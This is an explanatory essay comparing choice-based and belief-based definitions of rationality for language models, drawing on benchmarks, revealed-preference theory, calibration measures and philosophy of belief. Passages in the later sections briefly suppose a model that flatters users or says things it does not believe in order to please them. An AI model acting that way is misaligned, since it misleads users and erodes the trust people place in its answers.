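# Choosing an answer or producing one: two definitions of rationality for language models

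## Choosing and believing, with and without listed answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People rely on these systems for facts and advice, and researchers in computer science, economics and philosophy have begun to ask whether the models are rational. They do not all mean the same thing by the word. A model is rational on the Choice view if it picks the best available option, and on the Belief view if its beliefs fit the evidence, cohere with one another and are held with appropriate confidence.

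Both views come from older ideas about people. *Human Rationality in Research* (Hahn, 2026) contrasts inferring from smoke that there must be a fire with deciding whether to fight the fire with a bucket of water or a blanket. Philosophers call the standard for the inference epistemic (or theoretical) rationality: beliefs should fit the evidence. The decision falls under practical rationality, a large part of which is instrumental rationality, defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) as adopting suitable means to one's ends. The same entry describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing it with tonic makes sense given what she believes, so her instrumental reasoning is sound. Her belief is false, but whether it is also irrational depends on her evidence, such as whether the label read "petrol". The two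 standards are connected because choosing well under uncertainty usually means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability (what economists call expected utility), and those probabilities are beliefs.

Researchers who test language models also use this division. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models many questionnaires, puzzles and games first designed for humans, and labelled each one theoretical or practical. They labelled overconfidence theoretical and the sunk-cost fallacy practical, which fits the definitions above. But they also labelled the conjunction fallacy (rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone) and neglect of base rates practical. Both are mistakes about how probable something is, so by those definitions they belong under theoretical.

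### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce a free-form answer, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question gives the same reply each time. With random sampling, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the answer can vary between runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, if "Mount" has probability 0.5 and "Kenya" after "Mount" has probability 0.8, the answer "Mount Kenya" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

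A tester can score a list of options without having the model write anything. The tester gives the model the question, reads the probability it assigns to each option as a continuation, and counts the most probable option as its answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing this. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt shows the options with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. In a hybrid version, the prompt shows the options without letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the cloze formulation, the prompt contains only the question, but the tester still compares the full texts of the listed options. The probability of a full text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it and short answers are favoured.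 Testers often correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length.

The procedure produces two different numbers. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.20 and the three wrong options 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. The correct answer's own probability is 0.20, but its probability conditional on the list is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, because the second calculation excludes the 0.60 that the model assigned to everything else. Such details can change a conclusion. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two reasonable-looking setups, which differed in formulation, in the number reported and in some details of averaging, and the second ranking was largely the reverse of the first.

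Often the tester cannot read the probabilities. Companies that sell access to a model frequently withhold them, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which tests models on university-level mathematics questions, scored open models by the likelihood of each option and closed models by the text they wrote. Reading an answer letter from the first token can also fail when a model reasons at length before answering. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), it failed on all 425 rows for one such model, because every reply opened with a block of reasoning.

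A tester can also ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat token probabilities, confidence stated in words ("I am 80% sure") and behaviour such as hedging or refusing as separate signals, and warn that one can be accurate while another is not. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured token probabilities and stated confidence in five small models on a hard exam with ten options per question. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions. These models have at most 8 billion parameters and got fewer than a third of the answers right, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the strongest systems. Because the signals can differ, "the model's confidence" is ambiguous unless the tester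 says which one it refers to.

### The form of the question and the thing judged

A tester decides whether the question lists options and, separately, whether to judge the reply by a standard for choices or one for beliefs. Tests of all four combinations exist.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) surveyed a model's preferences using listed options. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They also swapped the order of each pair, in case the model favoured the first or second option regardless of content. Because these questions have no correct answer, one can judge whether the choices are consistent with each other, or whether the values behind them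 are acceptable, but not whether the choices are true.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also listed options, four per question, but they judged belief. The model had to pick an answer and state the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was right. Some of the questions were ones nobody could work out without having been there, like the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model with well-founded beliefs should report something near 25 on these, unless it has some reason to favour one option.

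When no answers are listed, a tester can judge a course of action. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a model writes an operational plan and a second model grades it against a rubric, listing each item the plan fails and quoting evidence. The grader's agreement with the majority of human experts was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with one another at only 0.43, so their majority view is a fairly loose standard. *Idea2Plan* (2025) applies a similar method to research plans, with the grading model marking one section at a time. A tester can also judge a belief without supplying candidate answers, by having the model answer a factual question in its own words and state how sure it is.

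| | Tester judges a choice | Tester judges a belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester lists options** | Forced-choice preference survey: Mazeika and colleagues ask which of two outcomes the model prefers | Multiple-choice exam with probabilities: ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a letter and the chance that it is right |
| **Tester lists none** | Free-form plan of action: in *MA-Bench* the model writes a plan and a grader checks it against a rubric | Free-form answer with stated confidence: "Canberra, and I am 80% sure" |

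A test can move between rows of the table while staying in the same column. *APTBench* (2025) turns open-ended planning into multiple choice. The model must pick the best plan from one reference plan and several copies damaged by shuffling steps or swapping them between stages. The tester is still judging a choice of plan, but the skill is somewhat different, since a model might spot a scrambled plan without being able to write a good one.

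A move between columns is harder to notice because the numbers can look identical. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the probabilities of the option letters as choice probabilities, so a model that is indifferent between A and B, and has no bias toward the first position, should give each letter a probability of one half. On a factual exam, the same probabilities would normally suggest that the model is unsure which answer is true. A reader can tell whether they express indifference or doubt only by looking at the question.

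People most often conflate the two distinctions in ordinary multiple-choice exams, where the model returns only a letter. The reply has the form of a choice, and the grade depends on whether the answer is true. The letter shows which answer the model favored, but not whether the model was nearly certain or barely leaned that way.

### Terms and their arithmetic

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A language model's probabilities are for the next token, not the state of the world, so it is not obvious how to get a credence from them. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of assent by the total probability of assent and dissent, ignoring all other replies. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the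 credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The proposal assumes that the model has beliefs, and it fails for a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration can only be judged over many answers.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how far a model is from perfect calibration, which scores 0. The tester sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right (0.75 accuracy), then gives 40 answers at 0.6 confidence and gets 24 right (0.60 accuracy). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

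ECE has known weaknesses. The model in the example got 69 of 100 answers right, so it could have scored a perfect 0 by attaching 0.69 to every answer, but a user couldn't use those scores to decide which answers to trust. The result also depends on how the tester groups the answers and which confidence signal the tester uses. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that rescaling the probabilities of the valid letters to sum to 1, instead of leaving them as they were, changed ECE by 0.149 on average, which is more than the total ECE in the example.

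Beliefs or choices are *coherent* when they fit together, and a tester can judge this without knowing which beliefs are true or which choices are good. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but coherence alone does not settle which. Credences can also fail to fit together. If a model has credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain, the total is 1.2, but probability theory requires 1. If the model bought bets at those prices, it would pay 1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out 1.00, and lose 0.20 whatever the weather. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses guaranteed losses of this kind to measure incoherence, which requires no answer key. Andrews also stresses that a model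 can pass every such test with terrible beliefs and terrible goals. For example, a model that has credence 0.99 that Paris is in Spain and 0.01 that it is not is coherent.

*Abstention* is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". It makes "accuracy" ambiguous. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right has an accuracy of 60 / 80 = 75% on the questions it attempted and 60% on the whole set. A model may also refuse for reasons other than doubt. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for specific words from well-known books, most of the refusals were about copyright. They scored every refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favored the models that refused the hard questions most often.

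### The founding-year example

Suppose a tester asks a model what year an institution was founded. The model has credence 0.30 in 1931, 0.15 in 1936, 0.10 in 1929 and 0.05 in 1941, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other years. The tester may list these four years as options, or list none and leave the model to produce a year.

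## Rationality as picking the best available option

Suppose the tester in the founding-year example lists the four years and gives one point for the right one. The expected score for each answer then equals the model's credence in it, which is 0.30 for 1931 and lower for each of the others. On the Choice view, the model should answer 1931, even though it has a credence of 0.70 that 1931 is wrong.

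The general rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*. Let P(s) be the chooser's credence that the world is in state s, and let u(a, s) be how good it would be, for the chooser, to have picked option a in that state. Then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. If several options tie for the top, any of them will do.

Utility need not be money. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its tests of language models with a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble pays $10 on average, so someone who values every dollar equally should take it. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount should take the $5, because its utility is about 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is only 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both people maximise expected utility, so an observer who sees someone take the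 $5 once can't tell whether that person made a mistake or prefers safety.

### What purchases reveal about preferences

Economists faced this problem with shoppers long before it arose with language models. Their solution, *revealed preference*, is to infer from many choices the preferences that could have produced them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Paul Samuelson's 1938 axiom to the testing procedures Hal Varian published in 1982.

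For example, a shopper has 100 to spend on coffee and tea each week. In the first week, a coffee costs 2 and a tea costs 1, and the shopper buys 40 coffees and 20 teas. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 10 coffees and 45 teas. Each basket costs exactly 100.

At first-week prices, the second basket would have cost 10 × 2 + 45 × 1 = 65. The shopper could have bought it and had 35 left but chose the first basket, which reveals a preference for the first. At second-week prices, the first basket would have cost 40 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 80, but the shopper chose the second. If the shopper always wants more rather than less, no ranking of the two baskets makes both purchases the best available choice.

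The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out this pattern, including longer loops that run through other baskets. If a shopper's choices reveal a preference for basket A over basket B, directly or through a chain, then A must have cost at least the full budget when the shopper bought B.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this one condition is enough. If a set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function, under which more is always better, that makes every purchase the best affordable one. If the purchases violate GARP, there is no such function. A result of this "if and only if" form is called a *representation theorem*. Afriat's version also comes with a mechanical check. Look for a utility number u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

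u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t, both at week t's prices).

For the shopper above, the first week gives u(2) − u(1) ≤ −35λ(1), so the second basket must have the lower utility. The second week gives u(1) − u(2) ≤ −20λ(2), so the first must have the lower utility. No numbers satisfy both inequalities. Had the shopper instead bought 10 coffees and 80 teas in the first week and 80 coffees and 10 teas in the second, each basket would have cost 170 in the other week, so neither purchase would have revealed anything about the other basket and the shopper would have passed.

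Andrews proposes using such theorems to evaluate language models because they make the check complete. If a model's choices satisfy GARP, they maximise some utility function, and no further test of the same choices can show otherwise. Many utility functions usually fit the same choices, so the theorem does not identify a single one, nor does it show that anything inside the model computes one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns against treating a pass as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function, because results change with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

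GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and most people fail it if they make enough choices. In the data that Aguiar and Kashaev use in *GARP-EFM* (2026), 154 consumers each chose under 50 budgets, and only 20 satisfied GARP. Researchers therefore also report how close a chooser came to passing. The usual measure is the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest proportion of every budget at which all the violations disappear. In the coffee example, the contradiction remains when both budgets shrink to 90, because the baskets the shopper passed over cost only 65 and 80. Below 80, the shopper can't afford the more expensive one and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 0.80. The average for the 154 consumers was 0.870.

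The CCEI can be 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose the second week's budget had been 80, and the shopper had spent it on 10 coffees and 35 teas. The first basket would then have cost exactly the second week's budget. These choices violate GARP, but any reduction in the budgets, however small, removes the violation. Andrews suggests drawing the prices at random from a continuous range, which makes exact ties like this vanishingly unlikely.

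In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, budget problems of this kind covering risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. But the problems had only two goods and fairly few budgets, and more of either would give a model more chances to make inconsistent choices.

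### Turning the axioms into test questions

Unlike the shopper, who knew what each basket contained, someone choosing between gambles doesn't know what they will get. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Tak and colleagues wrote test questions for each axiom.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example of a test |
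|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can rank any two options, or rate them equal | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked twice with the order swapped |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Three pairwise choices among a lie that saves a life, a silence that costs one and a truth that costs one |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100; the model should switch only once |
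| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not reverse the ranking | $30 or $20, and then a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases |

Earlier researchers had tried to turn the axioms into an exam with right answers. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) divided economic rationality into 64 abilities, from addition to auction design, and had GPT-4 Turbo generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 of them. GPT-4 Turbo also scored highest of the 14 models they tested, with 63.61% correct, but did no better than chance on the harder questions about strategic games. These scores are now only of historical interest, but the answer key still matters because the axioms often allow several answers and an exam needs one. In those cases the key counts the risk-neutral answer as correct, so a model that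 took the guaranteed $5 over the 10% chance of $100 would be marked wrong. So would the person with square-root utility, who satisfies every axiom. Raman and colleagues chose this key for simplicity and do not defend it as right in every circumstance.

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark builds in a different attitude to risk, giving a higher rationality score for taking fewer risks and for being less averse to losses. In one question, the model can accept or decline a gamble with equal chances of winning $80 and losing $50, which pays $15 on average. A model that accepts looks less loss-averse, which counts as rational, but also more willing to take risks, which counts as irrational. Expected utility theory supports neither rule, because it doesn't prescribe an attitude to risk.

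The rational answer to their game questions also depends on the model's assumed goal. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 40 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player 12. Zhou and colleagues score defection as rational, which is right for a player who cares only about their own earnings, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. A player who cares about the total should always cooperate, since the total is 80 rather than 62 if the other player cooperates, and 62 rather than 50 if the other defects. The game prompts printed in their paper instruct the model to maximise its own earnings, which largely settles which answer is rational in the games, but the loss-aversion question states no goal.

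Tak and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty. Their completeness and transitivity questions often let the model prefer anything, as long as its answers are consistent with each other. For continuity and independence, they tell the model to maximise monetary gain, so those scores also reflect arithmetic and instruction-following. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. The latter failed so often that Tak and colleagues advise against using them in economic or game-theoretic studies. Zhou and colleagues' results on cognitive-science questions were less consistent. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.77 against 0.68 for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.75 against 0.79 for the ordinary V3. Those questions test the axioms more loosely because they mix logic puzzles with questionnaires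 about thinking style.

The Choice view evaluates a model only by the option it picks, a limitation illustrated by one transcript from Tak and colleagues. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its reasoning, the model noted that it cannot receive money, went back and forth, and concluded that it should respond "Indifferent". It then chose the $30, which a test of choices scores as fully correct.

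Larger models now follow expected monetary value closely when given the numbers. In the gambles reported in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99.2% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure option and 2.6% of the time when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, at 83.5% and 10.8%. The older GPT-4o mini still gambled 53.6% of the time when the gamble was worth less. When the two options were worth the same, GPT-5.2 gambled on only 27.8% of trials, a mild preference for the sure option that expected utility theory permits.

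Models' moral choices are less orderly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral vignettes each and checked whether a single ranking of principles could account for the choices in each set. It could in 36 of the 60 sets, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12, the most for any model. Under a stricter criterion that required the model to favour one side of each comparison at least nine times in ten, only 8 sets passed, six of them GPT-5.2's.

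### Measuring a model against its own best answer

A model can also fall short on the Choice view by giving a worse answer than it could have given. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, define irrationality this way. They score each answer with a utility U between 0 and 1. A rational answer y° to a question is one with the highest expected utility of all possible answers. The *rational value risk* of a model is the average shortfall,

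R = E[U(y°)] − E[U(y)],

where y is the answer the model actually gives. "Risk" here means expected loss and has nothing to do with gambling.

No one can search all possible answers, so Qian and He usually sample K = 64 answers from the model, have a verifier score them, and treat the best one as the rational answer. For a maths problem, the verifier is an answer key that scores each answer 1 or 0. If 16 of the 64 samples are right, the best scores 1 and the average is 0.25, so the problem adds the difference, 0.75, to a total that is then averaged over problems. If all 64 are wrong, the best and the average are both 0, and the problem adds nothing.

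Sampling can miss a good answer that the model is capable of producing. If each sample is right with probability p, all K samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.05 and K = 64, this is about 0.04, so 64 samples nearly always include a right answer. With p = 0.001, it is about 0.94. If the model never produces a right answer, more sampling doesn't help.

The table shows results on MathArena, a set of competition problems released around the same time as the models or later, so the models are less likely to have memorised the answers. It splits each model's error rate into the share of problems where no sample was right and the remainder, which is the estimated rational value risk. Accuracy is 1 minus both.

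| Model | Average accuracy | No right answer in the samples | Rational value risk | Risk as a share of all error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.490 | 0.150 | 0.360 | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.569 | 0.183 | 0.248 | 57.5% |
| Tülu-3-70B, after supervised training | 0.024 | 0.717 | 0.259 | 26.5% |
| Tülu-3-70B, after reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.600 | 0.340 | 36.1% |

GPT-5.2 found a right answer to 85% of the problems at least once but was right only 49% of the time on average. Qian and He conclude that the main obstacle for strong models is using the good answers they can already produce. The comparison between the two GPT models is less reliable. Their table for these models gives no margins of error, and the margins for open models on the same problems were mostly between 0.08 and 0.10. Their general settings also capped replies at 1,024 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics.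 If the cap applied to the GPT models too, some of the "irrational" answers may have been cut off before they were finished.

In the Tülu rows, measured irrationality rose even though accuracy more than doubled. Between the two stages shown, the model also trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Irrationality rose because a problem counts toward it only once the model has solved that problem at least once, and the model began to occasionally solve problems it had never solved before.

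The measure is most open to objection here, because it uses an answer key to identify the right sample, and the model may be unable to do so. In the founding-year example, suppose the true year is 1941, in which the model has a credence of 0.05. If it samples years in line with its credences, 64 samples will include 1941 about 96% of the time. Subtracting the average score of 0.05 gives an expected risk of about 0.91 for this question. But the model had no good reason to pick 1941, since 1931 was the best answer given its credences. Its mistake resembles that of the woman who poured petrol into her tonic, whose choice was sensible given her false belief.

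Some of the measured risk is certainly of this kind. For Llama-3.1-8B on a standard set of 1,000 maths problems called MATH, Qian and He count 115 problems where at least one sample was right but no more than a tenth were. Each of these problems has a risk of at least 0.9, so together they make up more than a fifth of the model's total risk, which averages 0.479 per problem. The model might have recognised some of those rare right answers by checking its work, but we can't tell which ones from this measure.

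Other results show that ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Majority voting, in which a model samples several answers and gives the most common one, needs no answer key. On MATH, voting with 32 samples instead of 2 cut the risk of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3 from about 0.29 to below 0.10. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 67% of the time on MATH, against 47% with random sampling. In both cases the model already favoured better answers than the ones it typically gave, and failing to give them is a fault on the Choice view. Majority voting helped less on MathArena, the source of the high figures for the GPT models, so ignorance probably explains a larger share of those figures.

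Qian and He also ran tests in which the model was its own verifier. On open-ended chat requests, it compared each of its sampled replies with a reference reply and judged which was better. Since the model's own judgement sets the standard, the objection about outside knowledge doesn't apply. Three small models still had risks of 0.46 to 0.47 on UltraFeedback, one of the two chat datasets. However, a verifier that chose at random would give a similar risk of about 0.50, because at least one of the 32 replies sampled for each request would almost certainly win, while the average would be one half. The verdicts were not purely random, as repeated judgements of the same reply agreed at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but noise may have inflated the measured risks. The larger Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of only 0.16 on the same requests. Finding the best reply also took 32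 samples and up to five verdicts on each, so a model that sends a decent first reply to an everyday question may be making the better choice once computing time is counted.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Raman and colleagues test for independence, as do Tak and colleagues, but the two groups define it differently. Tak and colleagues mean the axiom about mixing gambles, while Raman and colleagues mean that adding a third option C should not change a model's preference for A over B. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a study of a commercial system that returns a probability for each option on a list, uses a version of the second definition for probabilities. In this version, the ratio of A's probability to B's should stay the same whatever else is listed. In the founding-year example, 1931 is twice as probable as 1936, and it should remain so if 1929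 is removed from the list.

People can have good reasons to break this rule. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also has frog's legs. The diner doesn't want frog's legs, but a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a good steak. Similarly, a language model choosing between helping with a lab report and declining might sensibly help, but might sensibly decline if the options also include "help me invent the data", because the extra option is evidence about the person asking.

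Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them to the chooser's objectives, values or norms. If that is right, a test based only on choices cannot establish irrationality.

Defenders of the Choice view can answer that the diner was choosing between different options, since steak from a good kitchen is not the same option as steak from an unknown one. This answer works, but its use has to be limited, because if every change to the list creates new options, no pattern of choices could be inconsistent. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) offers a more disciplined answer, making the standard of rational choice conditional on an outside norm so that a chooser can respect the norm and still count as rational. Defenders who adopt this answer concede a good part of Sen's point,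 because the tester then has to know the norm.

When testing models, testers need to ask whether a change to the list of options could have given the model information. Swapping the order of two options, as Tak and colleagues do, usually gives it none, so a changed answer is a fault. Adding "1936, by royal charter" to a list of founding years might help the model recall something relevant. A tester who marks the changed answer as an inconsistency could then be penalising the model for using evidence.

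### Bad ends and missing preferences

Sen objects that reasonable choices can fail consistency tests. Appalling choices can also pass them, as Andrews accepts. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence of this second problem when they inferred language models' utilities from forced choices. Larger models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms but sometimes had objectionable goals, although Ajayi and colleagues (2026) later found that a good deal of incoherence remained.

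The usual reply is that the Choice view applies only to how a model pursues its goals. Qian and He likewise distinguish a model with the wrong values from one that acts badly on the right values. The reply is fair, but it makes calling a model "rational" weaker praise than it sounds. If the utility function rewards flattery, a model that flatters perfectly has a rational value risk of zero. Making a model with bad goals more consistent could even make it more dangerous, since its choices would no longer undermine one another. Andrews therefore treats consistency checks as a supplement to other tests of a model's behaviour.

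More fundamentally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) dispute that maximising preferences is the right standard for AI, as Andrews notes. One reason to doubt this standard is the completeness axiom. A person may be unable to rank two careers, or two moral claims, without being mistaken, yet the completeness test that Tak and colleagues use counts "incomparable" as a violation.

The same issue affects the best-known counterexample to expected utility, which Maurice Allais devised. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. Textbooks usually call this a violation of independence. *Sensitivity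 to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same choices without violating independence, by dropping the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. The choices alone don't show which axiom failed, or whether the chooser did anything wrong.

With a language model, it is also unclear whose preferences the tester is measuring. Revealed preference theory assumes that one agent makes all the choices. Wen (2025), which Andrews also cites, found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it satisfy GARP much less often. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions and expecting consistency only within that role. Andrews also points to weaker sets of axioms, some of which let a chooser prefer known risks to unknown ones.

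These doubts matter much less when someone else supplies the goal. If a user tells a model to make as much money as possible and it takes $20 over $30, it has chosen badly, whether or not it has preferences. The doubts matter most for questions like the moral vignettes, where nobody told the models how to rank the principles. In 24 of those 60 sets, no single ranking fit the model's choices. In some of those cases the model may have been inconsistent, and in others there may have been no complete ranking for it to follow.

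## Rationality as forming well-supported beliefs

In the founding-year example, the model should answer 1931 on the Choice view. On the Belief view, it would be at fault if it flatly asserted 1931, because its credence in that year is only 0.30. The Belief view concerns what a model believes and how strongly, and the model's answer matters mainly as evidence of those beliefs.

On this view, a rational model must meet four conditions. Its beliefs should respond to evidence, so if it reads a charter dated 1931, its credence in 1931 should rise. Its credences in the different years should also cohere, which requires them to add up to 1. It should be no more confident than its evidence warrants, so if its only evidence is a passing mention in an old article, a credence of 0.30 may be right but 0.99 is too high. If it has no evidence, it should suspend judgement. A model can meet some of these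 conditions and fail others, for example by having coherent credences that no evidence supports.

All four demands assume that the model has beliefs, which many philosophers and computer scientists dispute.

### Whether a model has beliefs to judge

Hofweber and colleagues separate two senses of "rational". In the *deflationary* sense, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, whatever goes on inside it. Qian and He's rational value risk is deflationary, since it only compares the score of a model's answer with that of the best answer. The *representational* sense concerns internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and whether the system's behaviour comes from them in the right way. The Belief view needs this sense.

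A system without beliefs, such as a toaster, is *arational*, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person is *irrational* if they believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, because the norms apply and the person breaks them. A chatbot that contradicts itself could be either, depending on whether it has beliefs.

One argument that language models have beliefs is that they know Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. Hofweber and colleagues think this argument is too quick, because people can also learn about the world from things that carry information but know nothing, such as dictionaries and animal tracks in snow.

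They are willing to grant that models represent the world, and there is some evidence for this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The experimenters then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe had an error rate of 1.7%, so the model's internal activity carried detailed information about the state of the board.

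But representing something is not the same as believing it. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents a falsehood, and nothing has gone wrong. Someone who *believes* it has made a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues build their main argument on this difference:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
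2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states comes from what its training is meant to achieve.
3. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, is meant only to make the model predict how text continues.
4. So no internal state of a purely pretrained model is a belief.

Suppose most of the text on some subject repeats a myth. An internal state that leads the model to repeat the myth is false about the world, but it does what pretraining rewards. Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model with an accurate picture of the world. The model has this picture because it helps to predict text, and the model would be no worse with a simpler, false picture if that predicted the text better.

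The second premise looks the weakest. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a system's goal doesn't settle how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth in at least some areas. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, since they allow that a model may track the truth as a means to predicting text, but the comparison is still a problem for them. If the final goal of a selection process set the standard for every internal state, the standard for human internal states would be reproduction instead of truth, and humans would have no beliefs either.

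A more plausible rule is to judge each part by what it contributes. Hearts help animals reproduce by pumping blood, so a heart that can't pump is defective. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar case for models. Training keeps the settings that reduce prediction error, and some of those may reduce it by tracking the world. If so, pretraining alone could make truth the standard for some of a model's states. It would not be the standard for the state behind the myth, which reduced error in some other way.

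Interpretationists reject the first premise. On their view, which Goldstein and Levinstein trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires explain its behaviour well enough, whatever its internal states are for. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts much of what capable models say and decide, but much less of what weak models say and decide. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

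Interpretationism has its own difficulty with models whose behaviour changes when a user rewords a question. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so an instance playing chess and one writing poetry need not agree. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe. The second reply preserves the claim that the model has beliefs, but it implies that the model's answers are poor evidence of what those beliefs are.

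Researchers who distrust the answers can look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests, each a matter of degree, for whether an internal state is belief-like. The state should be accurate, cohere with other such states, work in the same way across topics, and affect what the model writes. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain that accuracy alone would show little, because a probe that can tell true sentences from false ones might be picking up something like desires, if those happened to line up with the truth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider such methods too fragile in general and want researchers to ground claims about a model's beliefs in its behaviour.

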